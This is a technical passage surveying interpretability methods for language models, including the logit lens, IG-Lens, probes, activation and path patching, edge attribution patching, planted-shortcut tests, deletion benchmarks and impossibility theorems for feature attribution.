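Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, asks between which two layers a decoder language model produces the probability of a token. The starting point is the logit lens, which takes the hidden state $h_l$ after a middle layer and applies the model's final normalisation and output head to it, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

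$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\mathrm{head}(\mathrm{norm}(h))\bigr)_y .$$

This gives a probability for token $y$ at every layer. IG-Lens draws a path from a baseline vector (the mean hidden state over the sequence) through the hidden states of the chosen layers in order. Each layer gets the integral over the segment that ends there:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{l} = \int_0^1 \nabla f\bigl(h_{k} + \alpha(h_{l} - h_{k})\bigr)\cdot(h_{l} - h_{k})\,d\alpha = f(h_l) - f(h_k) ,$$

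where $k$ is the chosen layer before $l$. The second equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus. Adding up the segments leaves the final probability minus the baseline's, so the scores are complete across layers, which ordinary layer scores are not.

But the equality also means that each score is the difference between two successive logit-lens probabilities. As with sequential IG, the integral is unnecessary because the whole vector moves at once. Nguyen's default implementation computes no gradients. It adds up the changes in $f$ along each segment, and the intermediate values cancel, so the result is the same with 4 steps as with 64.

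In this example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers "What is the capital of Vietnam?" with "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The tokenizer splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi". The scores and running sums for three of the answer's tokens follow. The layer 16 scores for "capital" and "is" come from subtraction.

| Token | | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
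| capital | Score | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 |
| | Running sum | 0.959 | 0.992 | 0.911 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| is | Score | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| | Running sum | 0.029 | 0.782 | 0.970 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| anoi | Score | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 |
| | Running sum | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.220 | 0.410 | 1.000 |

The running sums are the logit-lens probabilities, since the baseline's probability is practically zero for these tokens. Nguyen defines the onset of a token as the layer by which a fixed fraction of its probability is readable, and reports onsets at layer 12 for "capital", 13 for "is" and 16 for "anoi". Layer 12 is the lowest layer in the table, so its score covers everything from the baseline up to that point, and an onset of 12 means "layer 12 or earlier". The onset also depends on the threshold. "Vietnam" has an onset of 12, with 50.4% readable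 by then, but a threshold of 60% would have moved it to layer 14.

Nguyen criticises the logit lens as non-monotone and as biased, because the output head was made for the top layer. IG-Lens has both properties because it is computed from the same numbers. The tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer before applying the head, should reduce the bias, and the differences between its successive probabilities would still sum to the overall change in probability. Conductance uses one baseline, at the input, and its scores fail to sum to the change in prediction only when they are added across several layers. Nguyen mistakenly writes that conductance gives each layer its own baseline and so fails to sum to that change.

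The larger limit, which Nguyen acknowledges, is that $f$ contains no attention or MLP, so the method ignores everything a hidden state does through later blocks. Suppose layer 1 computes the class and stores it in a component that the head ignores, and layer 2 copies it to a component that the head uses. IG-Lens gives all the credit to layer 2, although removing either layer would undo the decision. It measures when the answer becomes readable to the head, not which layer produced it. Nguyen proposes a causal test, in which ablating the onset layer should lower a token's probability more than ablating other layers, but has not run it.

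For a BERT classifier, the equivalent would be to apply the classification head to the [CLS] state after every layer and take differences.

### Probes and early exit

As the marker states in Laya showed, a probe can find information at a depth where the network does not use it. *Why2Speak* therefore compares its probes with a classifier trained only on the words of the prompt. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes were only modestly better than this classifier, so most of what they found was already in the prompt's words. Laubrock found that the direction a probe learns may not carry over to other texts. In Gemma 3, a probe trained on newspaper articles separated the chat messages in the wrong order, with a median d′ of about −0.5.

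*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) trained a probe classifier on 9,216 activations, the total across all twelve layers. In one run, it selected 62 of them as reliably useful, and 31% of these were in layer 12, compared with 8% for an even spread. For one human-written article, replacing the 62 values with those from an AI-generated article raised the probability of "AI" from 0.007 to 0.654. But the same replacement flipped only 47 of 750 predictions. Many other activations evidently also carry information about whether a text is AI-generated, so the layers a probe relies on most are not the only ones that contain it.

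In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to decoder models that classified film-review sentences after seeing four examples. The words "positive" and "negative" rose to the top of the predictions in the first half of the network, and the models chose between them in later layers. In Pythia-6.9B, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer, whatever the sentence. At layer 1, more than 75% of this model's top predictions on ordinary text were among the ten most frequent tokens, so a lens applied to low layers may show little more than word frequency.

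Early exit stops the network at a middle layer and uses the prediction read out there as the output. This shows that the remaining layers were unnecessary for that prediction, which is more than a probe shows, but it doesn't show that the full network decides at that depth. Training the exits together with the network also rewards lower layers for making the class readable, so the exit depth then describes a different model from the one trained without exits. Gupta and colleagues ran early-exit experiments alongside their work on factual recall and parts of speech, but used patching for the classification tasks.

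Attribution can also explain a probe's output instead of the model's. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) trained a classifier on each layer and computed the saliency of that layer's hidden states for the classifier's output. The resulting maps look like layer IG, but they explain about thirteen different small classifiers, not the model's decision.

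### Patching by position

Activation patching runs the model on one text, replaces some hidden states with those from another text, and measures how far the output moves towards the other text's output. Replacing all of a layer's states produces exactly the other text's output at every depth, so, like the totals, the result cannot distinguish between layers. A patching profile can show something about depth only if each patch replaces just part of a layer.

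Even then, the architecture fixes both ends of the curve. If two texts differ in one word and the classifier reads only [CLS], patching that word's position at the embeddings has the full effect and patching [CLS] has none. After the last layer, the reverse is true. Training determines only where in between the effect moves from the word's position to [CLS], as it did between name tokens and markers in Laya.

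*For What Reason?* (2026) found such a crossing in LLaMA when the choice was between "able" and "unable". Replacing the hidden state at the final token left the decision fairly stable in the lower layers but flipped it from around layer 15. The paper adds that higher layers are passive because swapping their activations can't reverse the output. That may be true of what their attention adds, but not of the full hidden state at the final token, because after the last layer that state alone determines the next word.

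Gupta and colleagues patched the hidden state at the answer position from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question. When they patched after early layers, the model still answered with A, B, C or D. When they patched after later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". This change occurred at the same depth at which the tuned lens had shown the valid options becoming the top predictions, which is good support for the lens. However, the experiment shows where the model chooses the answer format, not where it judges the sentiment.

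Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, patched GPT-2 at all twelve layers and measured sentiment with a linear probe on the final layer. Patching the sentiment word had the most effect in layers 0 to 3. For changes of context such as negation and sarcasm, layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the summed effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%. Hatua concludes that GPT-2 detects word polarity early and integrates context late. However, the architecture alone would produce the first pattern in any model if the two sentences differ only in the patched word. It would also produce the second if the contextual patches covered the position that the probe uses. Only the shape of the curves between the first and last layers could distinguish GPT-2 from another network. The paper also gives the number of contextual phenomena as 14 in one place and 15 in another.

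What a successful patch carries needs checking as well. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) inserted states from texts with explicit emotion words into runs on texts without them. Patches from a text with a different emotion, such as rage into grief, succeeded in all cases in three models. The paper concludes that the patch conveyed that the text was emotional, and that the model then worked out which emotion from the text it was given. A patch of this kind can restore correct classification without containing the class. (The comparison with same-emotion patches rests on only eight pairs.)

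Two older studies applied both attribution and interventions to BERT classifiers. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". They then tested whether the network computes and uses the logical relation between the two object phrases. They swapped the state at one position and layer between examples, using a million ordered pairs per location, and checked whether the answer changed as a symbolic model of the logic predicts. Swapping the state after layer 4 at the adjective in the first sentence's object matched the predictions best. Probes found the same relation at nearly all of the locations tested, but swaps produced the predicted changes at only a few.

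Geiger and colleagues also computed IG for the hidden states. Scores were large at locations where swaps succeeded and small where they failed. This gives some support for using layer scores to find the positions that carry a decision. However, the scores could not show what those positions contained, which the swaps tested.

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, were less impressed by IG. Their method, DiffMask, trains a small network that takes a layer's hidden states and predicts which can be replaced with a learned baseline vector without changing the output. In a 12-layer BERT sentiment classifier, it could replace 67.6% of the states, and the F1 score rose from 37.9% to 38.9%. The states at [CLS] and [SEP] were the most important, although the model could do without both markers in the input. Near the top layer, it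 could do without almost all the other states. De Cao and colleagues suggest that [SEP] collects information from the sentence.

In a 24-layer BERT that answers questions, more than half of the hidden states were dispensable after layer 9, and the share rose steeply at layers 13 and 14. The DiffMask paper found no interpretable pattern in IG's scores for the sentiment model's hidden states. For the question-answering model, it blamed IG's diffuse word scores mainly on the zero baseline. On a counting task where the relevant hidden states were known, IG's scores had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.27 from the truth (the maximum is 0.69), compared with 0.00 for DiffMask's.

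### Which computation produces the label

None of the position patches above isolates what a single layer computes, because a hidden state contains everything the residual connection has carried up from earlier layers. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) used path patching, which replaces one component's output and lets only chosen later components receive the change.

They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after inserting an actor's name into a small number of negative training reviews, so that the name became a shortcut to "negative". The classifier got 83.1% of positive test reviews right when they contained a random name, but only 63.5% when they contained the actor's name. Path patching on 200 reviews traced the effect to three attention heads in the last two layers, one of them much stronger than the others. These heads attend to the name from the last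 position and write the label there. MLPs affected the label only indirectly, by supplying what the heads copied, and the first layer's MLP contributed the most.

To check this, Eshuijs and colleagues ran reviews with a random name and patched in only the route from the first MLP through these heads to the output. This reproduced 57% of the loss on positive reviews and 69% of the gain on negative ones, so a good part of the shortcut takes other routes. They call the heads' output a premature decision. It comes in the last two of twelve layers, so "premature" here means that it bypasses the context.

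The logit lens at the last position would probably show the label appearing in those two layers and would not show the first MLP's contribution. Layer IG after the first layer would give the name a high score, but that score would combine the name's embedding with what the MLP added to it. Separating the two would require attributing to the MLP's output, even though that output is not a full cut.

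## How can one test which ranking is right?

One can test a token ranking by replacing words or hidden states and measuring how much the logit changes. If input IG ranks "superb" first, replacing that word should change the logit more than replacing any other word. If layer IG ranks a position first at layer 6, replacing that position's hidden state after layer 6 should change the logit more than doing the same at any other position. The two experiments can have different results, so each attribution target needs its own test.

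### A correct ranking that fails the wrong test

Take again the [CLS] classifier whose lower layers copy the sentiment of "superb" into the hidden state at "but". Let $s$ be 1 if the text contains "superb" and 0 if a mask token stands in its place. After layer 11 both positions hold the value $s$, and [CLS] draws on "but" twice as strongly as on "superb":

$$h_{\text{but}} = s, \qquad h_{\text{superb}} = s, \qquad F = 2h_{\text{but}} + h_{\text{superb}} .$$

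| | "but" | "superb" |
|---|---|---|
| Input IG | 0 | 3 |
| Fall in the logit after masking the word | 0 | 3 |
| Layer IG after layer 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Fall in the logit after replacing the state at layer 11 | 2 | 1 |

Each set of scores agrees exactly with its own test. But anyone who tested the layer ranking by masking words would find that its top word has no effect and wrongly reject the ranking.

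A test at a hidden layer can replace the states with those of a baseline text, highest-ranked first, and plot how quickly the logit falls. These curves can be used to compare layer IG with conductance at one layer, but not to compare layers with each other. Every curve runs from $F(x)$ to $F(x')$, and after layer 12 replacing [CLS] alone completes the change, so any ranking with [CLS] on top gets a perfect curve there.

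Replacing one state at a time is also limited when states interact. In the "not good" network, setting either hidden unit to its baseline value of 0 removes the whole output of −1, so the test ranks the two units equally. Conductance gives them −1/6 and −5/6. The tie doesn't show that this division is wrong, because the test measures each unit's effect while the other is present, whereas conductance divides their joint effect between them.

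### Silencing one filter at a time

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested hidden scores on two convolutional networks, one for images and one for sentiment. The hidden units of such networks form filters, each of which looks for one pattern across the whole input. The researchers silenced one filter at a time, measured how far the output fell, and correlated the fall with four scores:

| Score | Image network | Sentiment network |
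|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Conductance clearly beats internal influence, whose correlation on the sentiment network has the wrong sign. Gradient × activation comes first on both networks, but Dhamdhere and colleagues say that the test favours it artificially. Gradient × activation uses the slope at the actual values to estimate the effect of setting one filter to zero while leaving the others unchanged, which is almost exactly the experiment. For the product $xy$ at (1, 1), each variable has a score of 1, and setting either one to zero lowers the output by 1, whereas complete scores have to split the output of 1 between the two variables.

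The experiment on the image network used 100 images and tested only the ten filters with the highest conductance for each image. It therefore shows how well the scores order those filters, but not whether important filters were left out because their conductance was low.

Silencing several filters together is a better test of scores that share credit among filters. Silencing filters in order of conductance changed the prediction after 3.7 filters on average, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Silencing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. Dhamdhere and colleagues don't report a similar figure for gradient × activation, which would be the most useful comparison.

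They also trained small classifiers on the filters that each method selected. With five filters, accuracy was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient × activation. With twenty, it was 88% and 84%. These results show that the selected filters distinguish the classes but, as with a probe, not that the original network relies on them.

### Replacing connections in transformers

Most comparable work on transformers scores the connections between components, called edges. An edge carries the output of one attention head or MLP to the input of a later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so patching each one separately with its value from a corrupted text is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in a component's output by the gradient at the later component's input.

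That gradient can be close to zero even when the edge matters, which is the problem that IG was designed to solve. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore averaged the gradient over $m = 5$ points between the embeddings of the two texts. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, their method, EAP-IG, computes

$$(z_u - z'_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v F\Bigl(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\Bigr) ,$$

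where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the actual and the corrupted text. The gradients follow the input path, as in conductance, but the factor in front is the total change, as in layer IG. The scores of this hybrid are not complete. Applied to the two hidden units of the "not good" network, with exact integrals, it gives −1/6 and −1/2, which sum to −2/3 instead of −1.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with activation patching on six tasks. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the patching scores on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. Kendall's tau over all edges favoured EAP, however, because most of the pairs tau counts consist of edges that hardly matter. When only the top 50 or fewer edges were compared, EAP-IG's overlapped more with patching's.

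One test is to keep only the highest-scoring edges, corrupt all the others, and measure faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that survives. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's selection was completely unfaithful until it contained 1,000 edges, a failure that EAP-IG avoided. But on indirect object identification (IOI), which requires completing a sentence with the right name, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while selections based on activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

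*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to larger models and added a version of EAP-IG that interpolates hidden activations instead of embeddings. This is the closest any test on transformers has come to comparing the paths that conductance and layer IG integrate along. The figures below show how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over selections of different sizes, so lower is better. ARC is a set of school science questions.

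| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | ARC easy, Llama-3.1 | ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, input path | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, hidden path | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

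Across the eleven combinations of task and model, the average is 0.068 for the input path, 0.075 for EAP and 0.095 for the hidden path. The hidden path has the worst average because of its two ARC scores for Llama. On the other nine combinations, it was better than the input path in four, equal in four and worse in one. The benchmark therefore gives no general reason to prefer either path.

The poor results of activation patching on Qwen are surprising, since the other methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues point out that they had to run it on fewer examples, and that it scores each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of corrupting many edges together. In a model they had trained to contain a known circuit, activation patching was worse than random scores at identifying the right edges.

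Later results are mixed. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) tested EAP-GP, a variant whose integration path is meant to avoid flat gradients. On IOI, the area under its faithfulness curve was −0.97, compared with 0.87 for EAP-IG. In preliminary trials for *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models balance parentheses, fast approximations such as EAP did not find reasonably faithful circuits.

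*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) kept the single backward pass but replaced the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956 over 100 IOI prompts. On subject–verb agreement in a small Pythia model, RelP and IG selected about equally faithful sets of features, though IG needed ten steps. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores components without corrupted texts by looking for directions that the gradients of paraphrases share. It reports results comparable to or better than those of EAP and its variants on twelve tasks.

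These studies score components for a whole task and mostly use decoders. Choosing between layer IG and conductance for the tokens of one review would still require replacing hidden states at individual token positions in a trained classifier.

### Planting a known shortcut

A researcher can test input rankings by creating a case with a known answer. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained sentiment and toxicity classifiers on data that included added texts with artificial tokens that determined the label. In the simplest version, one token indicated the class. In a second, that token counted only if another special token was also present. In a third, the order of two tokens decided the class.

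They verified that the models had learned the rules. On new texts with planted tokens, the models' accuracy was at least 99.7%, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. A good ranking should therefore put the planted tokens on top. The table gives the share of top positions (one or two, depending on the rule) that planted tokens took, averaged over three datasets and three rules.

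| Method | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, mean of the components | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| IG of the logit, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| IG of the logit, [PAD] baseline | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| IG of the logit, [MASK] baseline ([UNK] for the BiLSTM) | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME with 3,000 masked copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT is among the worst for the BiLSTM. How well a method does also depends on the rule. For the BiLSTM, gradient × input found every single-token shortcut, but when the rule required a second token, it found only 35% of the planted tokens in film reviews. With BERT and the [MASK] baseline, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered IG's average from 0.65 to 0.43 at 100 steps. All results come from one training run per model.

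For BERT, IG with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient × input in all nine combinations, whether it used 100 or 1,000 steps. Layer normalisation could explain this. It largely undoes the shrinking of the input along the path, so averaging the gradients over the points would leave the ranking unchanged.

The success of the gradient's length is consistent with the case for summing IG scores. The rule it clearly beat averaged the raw gradient components, which ignores how far the embedding moved and depends on the choice of axes, whereas the gradient's length stays the same when the axes rotate. The test also measures only whether the planted tokens rank first, not whether their signs or shares are right.

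It can't test a layer ranking either, because a correct one would follow the planted token's information to whatever position then holds it.

### Deleting words and keeping words

Ordinary texts have no known correct ranking, so most benchmarks delete the top-ranked words or keep only those. ERASER (DeYoung et al., 2020) measures comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted class's probability after deletion, and sufficiency, the fall when only the top words remain. Circuit studies apply the same approach to model components by corrupting everything outside a circuit or everything inside it.

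The two tests reward different things. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if their words are present, and compare a classifier that needs both words with one for which either word is enough:

| | $F = ab$ | $F = a + b - ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| IG score of each word | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fall in output after deleting one word | 1 | 0 |
| Output with only one word left | 0 | 1 |

Deleting one word at a time makes both words look essential in the first classifier and useless in the second. IG gives the same scores in both cases, so one can't predict the result of either test from the scores alone. Deleting words cumulatively helps with the second classifier, because the output falls once both words are gone.

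### Unfamiliar inputs and human judgement

A common objection to deletion is that a text full of gaps is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the text is strange and not because the deleted words mattered. Bastings and colleagues found signs of this in LIME's masked copies. On short film reviews with the rule that needs a second token, LIME's precision for BERT was 0.88 when it hid words with [UNK] and 0.62 with [MASK]. They suggest this is because fine-tuning included [UNK] but not [MASK].

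Deleting the same number of random words provides a control, but only if having unfamiliar inputs affects the model equally under ranked and random deletion. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model on the reduced inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. However, the retrained model may use different cues from the one under study.

Another response is to replace words or states with those from a real text. Mueller and colleagues favour this because each component then takes a value that it would have for some actual input. Hanna and colleagues cite a warning that setting activations to zero can break a model even when the affected components are unimportant. This was less of a concern in the convolutional networks, where filters often output zero in normal operation. But inserting a state from one text among states from another still creates a combination that the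 model might never produce.

The choice of replacement also changes what the test measures. Swapping "superb" for "dreadful" tests what distinguishes praise from criticism, while swapping it for [MASK] tests what the word contributes compared with having no word there. A fair test should therefore use the same reference that was used to compute the scores. *MIB* tests circuits using activations from a contrasting text. For GPT-2 on IOI, EAP's distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.03 when its scores also used such activations and 0.29 when they used average activations.

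One can compare a ranking with the words human annotators marked, which is how CA-LIG was evaluated on text. This requires no altered inputs, but it measures how plausible the ranking looks to people rather than how faithful it is to the model. A model with a planted shortcut decides by the artificial token, while an annotator would mark a word like "superb", so the comparison favors a ranking that omits the shortcut over a faithful one. Agreement with annotators is still useful if the aim is to help people highlight text.

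### What complete scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises a more general objection. It proves that attribution scores that are complete and linear, as IG's are, can fail to reveal how a model responds to changes in a feature. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

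Two models can give an input the same integrated gradients score even though a small change to that input moves their outputs in opposite directions. Suppose each model has one input, $x$, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$, then falls with a slope of −1. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at $x = 1$, so completeness gives $x$ a score of 1 in both models. But increasing $x$ slightly from 1 raises the first output and lowers the second.

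The theorem extends this to any pair of local behaviours. Suppose someone uses the score to decide which of two behaviours a model has near the actual input. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity} ,$$

where the two terms are the guaranteed rates of correct decisions when the first and the second behaviour hold. A coin toss does equally well.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, that the baseline reaches outside the range in question, and that the user has only the scores to go on. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Networks with ReLU activations meet this condition.

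It is hard to guarantee that a method works for every such model, and training might produce only well-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, but no text classifiers. IG was close to chance in almost all cases at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output. Simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

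For a token ranking, the usual question is what happens when a word is replaced by the baseline, which is a larger change than the local ones in the theorem. The two classifiers $ab$ and $a + b - ab$ show that IG's scores don't determine the effect of this change either.

The theorem generally still applies at a hidden layer, although Bilodeau and colleagues do not discuss this case, because layer IG and conductance are both complete and linear, and the part of the network above the layer is usually a rich non-linear function too. The exception is a linear head, where dividing a component's score by its change from the baseline gives the component's weight. This weight is the model's exact response to that component of the final vector, but not its response to the words.

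*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use different features. The result therefore matters more for claims about a task or a training method than for a test of one trained classifier.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. In their example, a model's output can't change faster than its input, and the question is whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs detect such a response more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. Masking words takes far fewer runs because each word has only one replacement. For a text of 20 words, 21 runs measure the effect of every single word, and another 190 cover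 every pair. Replacing the 20 hidden states at layer 6 takes the same number of runs, and each run computes only the layers above.
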